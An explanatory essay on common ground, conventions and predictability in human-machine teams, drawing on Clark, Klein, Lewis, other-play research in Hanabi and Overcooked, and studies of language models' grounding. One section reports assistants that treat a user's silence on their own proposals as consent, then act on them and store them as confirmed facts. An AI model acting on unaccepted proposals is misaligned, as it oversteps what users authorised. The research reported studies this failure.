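Sending a message doesn't ensure that the recipient understands it. Clark's joint action ladder has four rungs: attending to a message, perceiving what it says, understanding it and acting on it. When the drone reports a van on the east road, the commander might hear the alert but not read it, or read it and forget that the road is closed to traffic.

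It is usually safe to infer the lower rungs of the ladder from a higher one, because each rung depends on those below. If she sends a second drone after the van, she has almost certainly read and understood the report. Clark calls this downward evidence. It can occasionally mislead, for instance if she was going to send the second drone there anyway.

Success at one level of communication does not guarantee success at the next, so inferring the higher level from the lower is risky. A delivery receipt shows that a message arrived, and a "read" marker shows that someone opened it, but neither shows how the reader interpreted it. Partners make such inferences all the time because they would get nothing done if they verified every message, so they have to watch for signs that they were wrong.

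### The Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown

Klein and colleagues noticed one failure so often in the incidents they studied that they named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. It has four steps:

1. Party A believes that party B knows something.
2. B doesn't know it, and doesn't know that it ought to.
3. B therefore doesn't ask.
4. A takes the absence of a question as confirmation that B knows.

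One example is a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. After take-off, the airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and the air traffic control centre. He then turned to the roughly 30 other flights he was handling. The next control centre rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the old one. The captain agreed because he assumed that the controller knew about the storms. The controller had incomplete weather data and was concentrating on north-south traffic along the Florida coast. Neither asked the other, and the aircraft ended up circling south of the storms until fuel ran low. The crew then flew through the weather to land.

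The captain's mistaken belief that the controller knew about the storms also made an order to fly the old route seem to imply that the route was safe. Partners can interpret each new event to fit a mistaken belief in this way until a coordination surprise, an event that shows them they were wrong about each other.

Asking a question doesn't always give partners a shared understanding. Researchers using a flight simulator gave an airline crew a simulated fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge. A real leak would make the wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, because he was managing to keep the aircraft level, although it was handling badly. He had taken the question to be about himself rather than the aircraft, and he assumed that the other two crew members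 already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to work out that they were losing fuel.

The same breakdown can occur between the commander and her drones. Suppose she announces the closure of the east road at the morning briefing and enters it in the base log. She believes the drones have this information, because everyone checks the log. But the swarm's software doesn't read the log, and its map has no entry for temporary closures, so it can't detect that the information is missing. It accepts her patrol plan without requesting more information, and she assumes it has everything it needs. The drones then classify three vans on the road as ordinary traffic and report nothing. She concludes from their silence that the road is empty, and the coordination surprise comes when one of the vans reaches the gate.

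A human lookout could have made the same mistake, but had more ways to discover it. He might have overheard two drivers complaining about the closure or wondered why there was a barrier across the road. The software can only notice a gap that it was designed or trained to notice.

Klein and colleagues doubt that it generally works well to have the receiver repeat back what it has understood. In one of their own mishaps, a colleague who had to pass on "the presentation" sent the slides but not the handouts. To her the word meant the slides, so she had no doubt to report. They think it would have helped more to tell her the purpose, which was to let someone else give the same talk. Similarly, if a commander says "tell me about anyone using the closed road", the software may then detect that its map shows no closed road.

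### What an agent has to be able to do

To avoid such failures, an agent needs a record of what its partner knows, separate from its own knowledge. Wray and colleagues propose three models, called Me, They and We. Me is a simplified account of the agent's own understanding, They is its estimate of the partner's, and We is what it takes to be common ground. If Me contains the closure and They does not, the agent has a reason to mention it. If the commander gives an order that makes sense only given a belief missing from They, the agent should revise its estimate or ask. The proposal is a hypothesis, and Wray and colleagues report no test of it with operators.

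The agent also has to choose what to tell the commander. Passing on everything would keep the partners equally informed, but it would overload her. Van Diggelen and colleagues gave their simulated drones a function called proactive communication (ProCom), which weighs the value of a piece of information against the work it creates for her.

When a drone detects something, ProCom's first module rates how relevant it is to the commander. A possible enemy rates higher than a friendly civilian, and anything she has asked about rates high. A second module estimates how busy she is and what she already knows. A third uses both results to decide whether to tell her, and whether to use text or voice. Her screens stay almost empty until a suspicious contact appears. The drones' camera pictures then open so that she and the drone can classify it together, and the pictures close afterwards.

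An agent on a reliable network can hold a message until its partner is less busy, but on an unreliable one it should send relevant information whenever it can. It may also have to brief a partner whose help it will soon need, even if the information is of no use to her yet.

ProCom's weak point is its estimate of what the commander knows. If the software wrongly infers that she has seen the van, it withholds the report and becomes party A in the breakdown. She can't tell whether ProCom has withheld a report or the road is empty. Van Diggelen and colleagues demonstrated the function in a simulated camp and left its validation to later work, so they had not yet measured how often such errors occur.

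An agent must also be able to confirm that it has understood and to find out whether its partner has. The TNO group's message language includes "understood" and "not understood" as standard replies. "Understood" is supposed to mean that the receiver interpreted the message correctly, but the receiver judges that for itself. A stronger confirmation would include a detail that the receiver would get wrong if it had misunderstood. If the software answered "I will treat vehicles on the east road as ordinary traffic", the commander could correct it at once.

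### How language models establish common ground

Speakers use *grounding acts*, such as clarifying, acknowledging and asking follow-up questions, to establish that they understand each other. Language models can produce these easily. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared people's contributions to conversations with those that GPT-3.5 generated in their place. The model produced 64.3% fewer follow-up questions and 83.4% fewer acknowledgements on average. In two of the three sets of conversations, those on emotional support and persuasion, it never asked for clarification.

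In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analyzed logs of real use from two chat services. Users clarified in 6% of their turns, and the models in 2% of theirs. Users also asked about sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the models did. In 45% of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

The clarification figures should be interpreted cautiously because they compare users with models, which have different roles. In a third set of conversations, people played the assistant and also clarified in only 2% of their turns, but their users had to correct a misunderstanding in 3% of turns, compared with 18% with the language models. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the sets, but it suggests that the number of questions matters less than whether the assistant asks when it needs to.

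Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In one of the services, 12% of users' first turns signalled a failure of understanding, but after one such turn, the next had a 30% chance of signalling another.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 real opening requests. For each request, the model should clarify, ask a follow-up question or just answer. The models of the time averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed only an answer and on about 2% of the others. A small model improved to 54% when a second program predicted which requests would cause trouble and prompted it to ask. Some of the test's labels are debatable. It marks "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but many users would rather have a list of causes first.

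Asking more questions may also lead people to miss errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that answering a clarifying question makes people feel understood and so less inclined to check the answer they then get.

#### Tests with a shared task

Researchers have revived a classic kind of experiment to test whether partners come to understand each other, which counting questions doesn't reveal. One partner, the director, describes objects that the other, the matcher, has to pick out. Human pairs normally become faster and more accurate from round to round because they can build on the descriptions that worked before.

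In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 89 pairs play four rounds of a matching game by text. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5.2, or one of each. One partner, the director, described 12 pictures of baskets in order, and the other, the matcher, chose from 16. The baskets had no obvious names.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over four rounds |
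|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% |
| Person and AI | 22 | Lowest at the start, with no improvement |
| AI and person | 17 | Started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round |
| AI and AI | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% |

The human pairs also used fewer words each round, and one pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent". The AI directors kept giving long descriptions, added details to ones that had already worked, and sometimes lost track of the order. The AI matchers often repeated a description in full before placing a basket, and still placed the wrong one. On Clark's ladder, repeating the words is evidence of having perceived them, but a partner could easily mistake it for evidence of understanding.

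Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5.2 showed no ability to build common ground is stronger than their data allow, because they had set the model to answer without reasoning first, to keep the conversation quick. When they let it reason, AI pairs finished the fourth round with 92% to 100% accuracy, although each setting had at most two runs, accuracy did not climb steadily, and the pairs stayed wordy. The main result therefore applies best to fast replies, which are also what a person in a live conversation wants.

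Poelitz and colleagues had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older model. One partner knew the target pattern and the other built it with four of 24 similar pieces. Pairs solved more puzzles when the partner giving instructions could see the work in progress. In earlier studies, human pairs without that view talked more to make up for it, but the mixed pairs clarified and repaired misunderstandings less. When one participant asked "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. In another session, the model placed a piece without rotating it, learned that it had to be rotated, and made the same mistake in the next puzzle.

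The participants adapted more than the model did. Many adopted its internal piece numbers, such as "ID16", although they then had to remember them or look them up. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles, with or without the view.

Seeing a partner's work can make up for much poor conversation. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) tested pairs of language-model agents on the Map Task, in which a guide describes a route for a follower to draw. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, accuracy rose from 52% to 98% when the guide could watch the drawing. One guide running on Llama-4 sent its partner towards a "stone wall" without checking that the partner's map showed one.

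They also gave some agents instructions based on Clark's theory, with uneven effects. In a task where each agent held different facts about several candidates and messages were limited, two models scored perfectly without the instructions and zero with them. In the logs from this task, agents sometimes treated the theory as advice to be polite and agreed early instead of finding out what the others knew.

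#### Remembering what the partners agreed

Wray and colleagues complained in 2022 that an agent could not follow a reference to a problem it and its partner had solved the day before. Personal assistants now keep records across weeks of conversation, which ought to help them keep track of the public events so far. In October 2026, *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) tested whether these records distinguish what the assistant proposed from what the user accepted.

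In one scenario, the assistant offers to turn down all future sales pitches without asking. The user either agrees or changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user agreed, and ask first if the user changed the subject. Each of the 160 scenarios had five versions, for 800 test cases in total. The main score, sensitivity, is the share of matched pairs in which the assistant gets both cases right, so an assistant that always acts or always asks scores zero.

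Four fast, inexpensive models scored between 3% and 14% even when given the complete conversation. With special memory systems, the best score rose only to 23%, although one of those systems scored 75% on a test of tracking users' changing preferences. When the models had the full conversation, 71% of the errors occurred even though the evidence was available. An ignored proposal was also worse than no proposal, making the models 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to carry out the action.

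This is the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown with the agent as party A. The agent takes the lack of an objection as consent, and the user doesn't know that anything is left to settle. The error can then become permanent if the agent stores it in memory. When two complete assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept proposals that the user had ignored, they stored 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

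Performance improved a great deal when the researchers labelled each proposal as accepted or not. With these labels, one model's sensitivity reached 43%, and 73% when it could reason before acting. Reasoning over the raw conversation gave only 16%. The researchers then built an add-on that records who proposed what, whether the other party accepted and where the agreement applies. It checks this record before any consequential action. With the full conversation available, the add-on raised two models' scores from 6% to 56% and from 13% to 49%.

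The test histories were artificial, and acceptance in them was explicit. In a sample of real chats, users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not respond to another 24%, and the agents reacted to both in much the same way. If a commander says nothing when a drone suggests a new patrol route, the commander may have agreed to it or may have been busy on the radio.

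## Shared conventions: how partners settle on the same way of acting

Even partners with good common ground often have to choose between several equally good ways of acting. When a drone and a helicopter fly towards each other, they avoid a collision if both turn right or both turn left. Each may know exactly where the other is and still not know which way it will turn.

Game theorists call this a coordination problem. If the pilot and the drone turn the same way, each gets a payoff of 1, and otherwise each gets 0. The philosopher David Lewis used such problems in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how people come to drive on the same side of the road or use words with the same meaning. In his account, a convention is one of several stable solutions to a recurring coordination problem.

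The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his full definition. A regular way of acting, R, is a convention in a group if the following holds whenever the situation arises:

- everyone follows R;
- everyone expects everyone else to follow R;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all follow R, provided that at least all but one do;
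- everyone would prefer that all follow some alternative, R′, provided that at least all but one did.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which is the endless chain of mutual belief with "knows" in place of "believes".

The fourth condition makes a convention stable. A pilot who expects drones to turn right has no reason to turn left, and she also wants the drones to keep turning right. The fifth makes it arbitrary, since turning left would work just as well if everyone did it. A convention can arise without anyone agreeing to it. David Hume, whose ideas Lewis developed, gave the example of two men in a rowing boat who row in time without having promised to.

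Philosophers have disputed almost every part of this definition. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that there is an alternative, as when an isolated society believes its language is the only possible one. Others reject the requirement of common knowledge. These objections matter for machines because a drone with a fixed instruction to turn right has no expectations about pilots and no record of an alternative. It doesn't meet Lewis's definition, but it might meet a weaker one. In practice, if everyone else switched to turning left, the pilot would follow, but the drone would keep turning right until someone reprogrammed it.

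### Four coordination devices

Convention is one of four coordination devices that Klein and colleagues take from Clark. The commander and her drones could use all of them in one morning:

- Agreement. The commander tells the swarm to stay away from the well until noon, and the software confirms. Engineers can store such promises as explicit work agreements.
- Convention. A drone meets a helicopter and turns right, because the rules of the airspace require it and the pilot knows them.
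- Precedent. The first time a drone found a parked van, the commander asked to see it from behind. With the next van, the drone sends that view without a request.
- Salience. A drone's camera fails while it is following a car, and a second drone is just behind. Taking over with the second drone is the obvious next move for both the commander and the software.

Conventions come from outside the activity, while precedents arise within it. Klein and colleagues expect salience to be the main device in teams with long practice, because it requires little communication. But relying on salience is risky between people and machines, because they may detect different things. If the software doesn't detect that the second drone is close by, nothing about the situation will make that drone stand out to it.

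A precedent can grow into a convention. *The Design of an Activity*, a text from Brandeis University, describes a woman who has to push her husband's wheelchair through doorways after he breaks his leg. At first they don't know when to open the door or where to put the chair. With practice, each learns what they can count on the other to do, and when. Another couple would probably arrive at a similar routine, because doors and wheelchairs are much the same everywhere. Where the surroundings don't favour one solution, different pairs may settle on different ones.

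### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues at Facebook AI Research reduced this problem to a small game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no labels or positions, so the players can't tell the nine apart.

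A player who wants the full reward has to pick at random from the nine levers that pay 1.0. If the partner does the same, they match one time in nine, so each has an expected payoff of 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11. If both choose the odd lever, they always match and receive 0.9. The lever with the lowest reward is therefore the best choice if the partner reasons the same way.

Self-play, the standard way to train a game-playing agent, leads to the opposite choice. An agent plays repeatedly with a copy of itself and adjusts its strategy to raise the score. Both copies might settle on the fourth lever and earn 1.0 every time from then on. A second pair in another laboratory might settle on the seventh. Each pair's solution is stable and arbitrary, much like a Lewis convention, but only that pair shares it, so an agent from the first pair and one from the second earn nothing together.

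In symbols, self-play looks for the strategies π¹ and π² with the highest expected reward J(π¹, π²). Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, instead maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a random relabelling of everything that the rules treat as interchangeable. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers for one of the players. A strategy of always pulling the fourth lever now succeeds only one time in nine, while the odd lever keeps its place and still pays 0.9. Over 30 training runs, other-play agents chose the odd lever and went on earning 0.9 with strangers. Self-play agents earned 1.0 in training and failed with strangers.

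People could usually tell the levers apart in some way, such as by position. They might all choose the leftmost one, just as two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark. Schelling called such solutions focal points. They depend on associations that the players already share, and an agent that has only played with copies of itself shares none with a person.

### Hanabi

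Hu and colleagues also tested their method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game that Attig and colleagues later used to try out their questionnaire. Two players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each sees the other's hand but not their own. A player can spend a token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three wrongly played cards end the game, and a perfect score is 25.

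In the card game Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable under the rules, like the nine equal levers. Pairs trained by self-play turn colour hints into codes. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another training run took this as a request to play the second card. Agents trained with one leading method averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents that had trained separately. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already found that mixed pairs of learning agents scored slightly above zero.

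Other-play raised the average between separately trained agents to 15.32. When the agents also practised predicting which cards were playable, it reached 22.07.

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost 45% of games by making three mistakes. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost 85% of games that way. The self-play agent had scored about 21 with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training, so playing well with similarly trained agents evidently did not ensure that it would play well with people.

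For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for human pairs on a Hanabi website. The comparison is rough because online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is no longer possible.

Other-play's better score did not make people like it as a partner. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared it with SmartBot, a program with common human conventions written into its rules. Twenty-nine adults played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. Scores did not differ significantly, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Participants nevertheless preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, and felt that they and SmartBot understood each other better. They were divided only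 on which agent demanded more mental effort.

One participant scored 70 points over three games with other-play and 35 with SmartBot, but still reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The 19 experienced players rated other-play much lower than the 10 novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. After the agent ignored several hints, one person complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

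Siu and colleagues attribute this partly to other-play's assumption that the partner has also prepared for strangers by avoiding arbitrary conventions. But human Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and review them afterwards. An expert therefore brings many conventions that a novice lacks, and has more to lose when the partner ignores them. Other-play also failed to prevent some private codes, such as a colour hint that meant "discard the fifth card".

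### Overcooked

Hanabi players coordinate through hints, and Overcooked players through movement. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a plate, repeating this as many times as they can before time runs out. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a research version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) because they suspected that the success of self-play in Go and similar games would not carry over to cooperation. If a player expects perfect play, a mistake by an opponent helps that player, but a mistake by a partner hurts both of them.

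Researchers recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game in five kitchens, with about 16 games in each, and trained a simple program to imitate them. They then trained an agent to cook with this program. Sixty people recruited online each played with this agent or with one of two agents that had trained only with other agents. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two.

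In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it had settled on one direction of travel and kept bumping into people until they gave way. The agent trained with the imitation usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions.

The difference between the agents was smaller with real people than with a simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them. A good team score can therefore hide that the person is doing all the adapting.

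### Coordination with strangers now

Human data is expensive to collect, so researchers began to train agents with populations of artificial partners instead. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the resulting agent, CoMeDi, outscored an expert human partner on average.

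Training an agent with partners that follow varied conventions doesn't prepare it for everything people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent working with a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The agent added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had varied, but they all sought the highest score, so it wasn't prepared for someone with a different preference.

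*PopGen* (2026) shows how narrow a self-play cook's habits can be. It paired agents with simulated partners that did only part of the work. When the partner only plated and served soup, the self-play cook put no onions in the pot, while an agent trained with a more varied population put in about five per game. When the partner only filled the pot, the self-play cook fetched a plate 22 times per game but never served any soup. The agent trained with the more varied population also did poorly with this partner, serving less than one soup per game.

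Other researchers have tried to make agents choose a convention during the game. The agent in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) estimates what kind of partner it has and switches to the strategy that suits that partner. It coordinated better in simulated kitchens, but it may treat two different strategies as the same if its list of concepts is too coarse. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained an agent with a range of imperfect partners. In 60-second games with 40 people, the agent scored higher than earlier agents and collided with its partners less often. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) extended the experiments to teams of three.

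All these methods assume a familiar kitchen. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues wondered whether training self-play agents in many kitchens would be enough to teach them more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that it helps but does not remove private conventions. In one of their tasks, which closely resembles a lever game with two levers, two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same goal out of two. A self-play agent trained with many goal locations coped with new locations but did worse with a new partner. When both the locations and the partner were new, it earned about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

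Zhang and colleagues' agent trains in computer-generated kitchens with partners that also learned in such kitchens. It also practises predicting what will happen next, which requires anticipating its partner. Seventy-three people each played a short game with this agent and five others, in kitchens that were new to it but familiar to four of the others. It scored highest, and people found it the most adaptable and less frustrating than the others. This is good evidence that agents can learn to coordinate with strangers in places they have never seen, at least in a short game with a simple goal that both partners already know.

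Researchers have also made progress in overcoming Hanabi players' dislike of learned partners. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, above those of rule-based agents. At the first level, such an agent takes hints literally, so "these cards are red" conveys only that they are red. At the second level, it assumes that its partner plays this way, and higher levels build on that. The agent's conventions therefore start from meanings that a person also knows.

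The team's score predicted people's ratings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.20 once the researchers left out an agent that moved at random. Obvious blunders seemed to matter too. Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent would lose 9 points on a 35-point teamwork scale if, in one more move out of every hundred, it discarded a card it knew to be playable. None of the serious agents made this mistake even that often in games with other agents, so the figure is an extrapolation. Participants could also mark moves as questionable during play. Of the discards they marked, 13% were cards the agent knew to be playable, and of the played cards they marked, 43% were cards the agent knew to be unplayable. An agent that breaks a common-sense rule for a clever reason may lose its partner's confidence before the reason becomes clear.

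### Writing conventions down

Armed forces, hospitals and airlines usually write their conventions down as procedures, doctrine (an armed force's agreed principles for how it operates) and rules of engagement, which state when force is allowed. Like a label on one lever in the lever game, a written rule shows partners which option to choose. Two machines from different manufacturers, trained separately, can coordinate if both follow the same rule book, and a soldier who has never worked with either can use the rule book to predict what they will do.

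*Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, proposes machines whose quick decisions agree with Australian doctrine, but reports no trial of them. The machines would estimate the situation, compare courses of action and choose one that achieves the commander's intent, as an officer would. The article emphasises situations in which communications fail, because teammates who cannot talk have to rely on what they already expect of each other.

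Klein and colleagues note that standard procedures can also prevent an early step from interfering with a later one, and show the parties where they will have to coordinate. The level of detail varies with the work. A crime laboratory prescribes almost every step in handling evidence, a surgical team prescribes somewhat less, and a product design team very little.

But no procedure covers everything. Suppose the unit's rules require a drone with a low battery to return along the northern corridor, and a medical helicopter is using that corridor to evacuate casualties. A human pilot would understand that the rule is meant to keep traffic orderly, and would wait or ask for another route. A drone that applies the rule literally flies into the helicopter's path. Anyone who knew the rules could predict this, but the commander, who is thinking about the casualties, may expect the drone to make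 an exception.

Written rules can also fail when they conflict. *The Design of an Activity* lists several customs for going through a door: men open it for women, younger adults for the elderly, and anybody for a person in a wheelchair. When an older man and a younger woman arrive together, two of these customs conflict, and one of the two people has to reach for the handle to show which custom they are following. A drone ordered to keep a suspicious van in sight and to land when its battery is low can face the same kind of conflict. The rule book can rank the two orders, but only if its writers foresee the clash.

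Klein and colleagues therefore expect every plan to need adjustment, however much foresight went into it. With set procedures, partners don't have to negotiate routine cases, but the partners still need a way to tell each other when a case is no longer routine.

### Whether language models inherit human conventions

Unlike agents trained by self-play, agents trained on human writing learn many human conventions during training. If Lewis is right that language rests on convention, a model learns a vast number of them by learning to use words as people do. Its training text also describes traffic rules, etiquette and military procedure. The model can usually state such conventions when asked, but that doesn't show that it will make the same choices as a human partner.

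In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) compared how language models and people choose in a stag hunt. Two hunters on a small grid can each catch a hare alone for one point, or catch a stag together for five. The models were given the distances to the animals in 15 layouts and answered "stag" or "hare". They measured how closely the answers agreed with those of two game theory experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.60 and Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.58. Thirty people with little knowledge of game theory scored 0.07.

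The models' choices were closer to the experts' than ordinary people's were. This could be a drawback in a teammate, because a model that chooses as if its partner were an expert may go for the stag while the partner goes for a hare. The choices also depended on the instructions. In one example, adding the sentence "You are risk averse" changed the answer from stag to hare.

These models are old, and the experiment is only indirect evidence about conventions. The choice isn't arbitrary, because a stag is worth more to both hunters than a hare, and the models didn't play repeated games with a partner, so no convention could form. Schelling's question about meeting in New York would be a better test. No meeting place is best in itself, so if a model and a group of people kept choosing the same one, they would have to be drawing on shared associations.

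Many useful conventions never appear in training text, because they belong to a single unit or crew. An agent has to learn these from precedent, as a new recruit does. Zeng and colleagues' basket game tested a similar ability, and GPT-5.2 did poorly when it had to answer without reasoning first.

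## Interpredictability: predicting a partner and being predictable

Conventions help partners predict each other in recurring situations, but they don't cover many details of a particular task, such as how long a drone will need to search a given farm or how soon it will stop if it finds nothing.

Klein and colleagues count such estimates as part of interpredictability, along with estimates of how hard an action is and how much skill it needs. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, an outline of Johnson's three requirements, describes interpredictability in terms of planning. Partners should act predictably enough for others to plan around them, and should account for others' likely actions in their own plans. If the commander wants to send out a patrol at seven, she has to know whether the drones will have finished checking the road by then. The drones' software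 should predict that the patrol will need cover, and avoid sending every drone to recharge at ten to seven.

Accurate expectations also let a person learn from what a partner doesn't do. If drones always circle a parked vehicle and one flies straight down the road, the commander can infer without a message that nothing is parked there. She will be wrong if the drone's routine differs from the one she has in mind.

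People often predict what a colleague will do by asking what they themselves would do. Klein and colleagues consider this reasonable in many settings, though less powerful than imagining the situation from the colleague's point of view. The first method works poorly with machines, which rarely reach decisions the way their users do.

### The deleted altitude limits

Nadine Sarter and David Woods demonstrated the problem in a flight simulator study published in 2000, which Klein and colleagues retell. A pilot programs an approach to runway 24L, including the altitude limits that air traffic control has set for points along the way. The controllers then switch the landing to runway 24R because of an equipment failure. When the pilot enters the new runway, the automation confirms the change but also deletes all the altitude limits, which still apply. The only sign is that two indications disappear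 from the displays.

Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what the automation had done. The other 14 noticed at some point, but only 2 of them recovered before the aircraft exceeded the limits.

The pilots expected a change to one part of an instruction to leave the rest in force. A human co-pilot would have kept to the limits, because both people would have known that the choice of runway didn't affect those limits. The automation instead went back to its baseline settings when the runway changed. The software, in turn, had no way to predict that a pilot who changed the runway would still want the limits.

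Experience gave the pilots little protection, although the scenario contained a trap, so the figures don't measure how often such surprises happen on ordinary flights. In an earlier review of their research, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) found that these surprises are most likely when a machine acts without having just been instructed to, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback. In the runway case, nobody had asked for the deletion, the pilots didn't anticipate the rule behind it, and two missing indications were easy to overlook.

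Crews usually discovered a mismatch when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend. The displays seldom alerted them earlier. This may explain why many of Sarter and Woods's pilots noticed the problem but few recovered from it.

On real flights, most of these breakdowns had no serious consequences because pilots found ways to compensate, but a few contributed to accidents. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they could teach only a basic set of modes, the settings that determine how the automation responds to an input. Pilots learned the others on the job. Airlines disagreed about which modes were basic, and modes with the same purpose had different names on different aircraft. Woods and Sarter recommended simplifying the modes, especially where the automation switches between them by itself.

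A partner also needs to predict when the machine will no longer be able to handle a situation. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, an autopilot can correct for it without telling the crew until it reaches the limit of its authority. The crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already in trouble. A human pilot at the controls would have mentioned that the aircraft was getting harder to fly.

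### Reliability, consistency and trust

According to Woods and Sarter, designers sometimes answered complaints about such incidents by saying that the system had "performed as designed". This may well have been true, but it concerns reliability, which is how well a machine does its task, rather than whether people can predict what it will do. One drone may find nearly every vehicle on the road but choose its route by a calculation that nobody on the base can follow. Another may miss every vehicle parked under trees. The second drone is less reliable, but a commander who knows its weakness can predict where it will fail and post a sentry there.

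Consistency means doing the same thing each time in the same conditions. The cockpit automation was consistent because it was designed to delete the old entry whenever a pilot made a new one. Consistency helps a partner only if the partner knows the rule and can recognise when it applies, so a machine with many modes may follow its rules perfectly and still regularly surprise its users.

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone or something. The pilots who overlooked the deletion relied on the automation even though they predicted its behavior wrongly. Someone who correctly predicts that a machine will fail may refuse to rely on it. According to Klein and colleagues, people readily hand tasks to simple mechanisms whose workings are easy to see, but are more reluctant with complex agents. The intelligence that lets an agent handle unusual situations also makes people less confident that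 they can predict it.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

The pilots Sarter and Woods studied knew what the automation was supposed to achieve but mispredicted how it would act. Other research examines the reverse inference, where a person has to infer a machine's goal from its actions. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that a movement that makes one of these inferences easier can make the other harder.

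Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up a green object that stands close to a red one. An observer who knows the goal will probably expect a straight reach, which makes that the predictable movement. But a straight reach may at first look much the same for either object, so it doesn't help an observer who doesn't know the goal. The robot can make its goal clear sooner by swinging out on the green object's far side, away from the red one. Dragan and colleagues call this legible motion. Handwriting can also be predictable without being legible, as when people scrawl in their diaries just as their friends would expect.

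Let ξ be a movement and G the robot's actual goal. Predictable motion maximises P(ξ | G), the probability of the movement given the goal. Legible motion maximises P(G | ξ), the probability of the goal given the part of the movement that the observer has seen, and should do so as early as possible. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(G | ξ) = P(ξ | G) P(G) / Σ P(ξ | G′) P(G′),

where the sum runs over all the possible goals G′, including the real one. The prior P(G) is how probable the observer considers a goal before the robot moves.

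In the following invented example, the robot is reaching for the green object and the observer initially considers both objects equally likely.

| Start of the movement | Likelihood if the goal is green | Likelihood if the goal is red | Probability of green after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Exaggerated | 0.2 | 0.02 | 91% |

For the direct movement, the calculation is (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6. For the exaggerated one, it is (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91. An observer who knows the goal is one third as likely to expect the exaggerated movement as the direct one. The exaggerated movement still reveals the goal better, because it would be even less likely if the goal were the red object.

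To calculate such likelihoods, a robot needs a model of what the observer expects. Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect efficient movement, and represent this with a cost C, such as path length. The probability of a whole path is proportional to exp(−C), so each additional unit of cost makes it about 63% less probable. The start of a movement is then good evidence for a goal if it lies on an efficient path to that goal and would be a detour on the way to any other.

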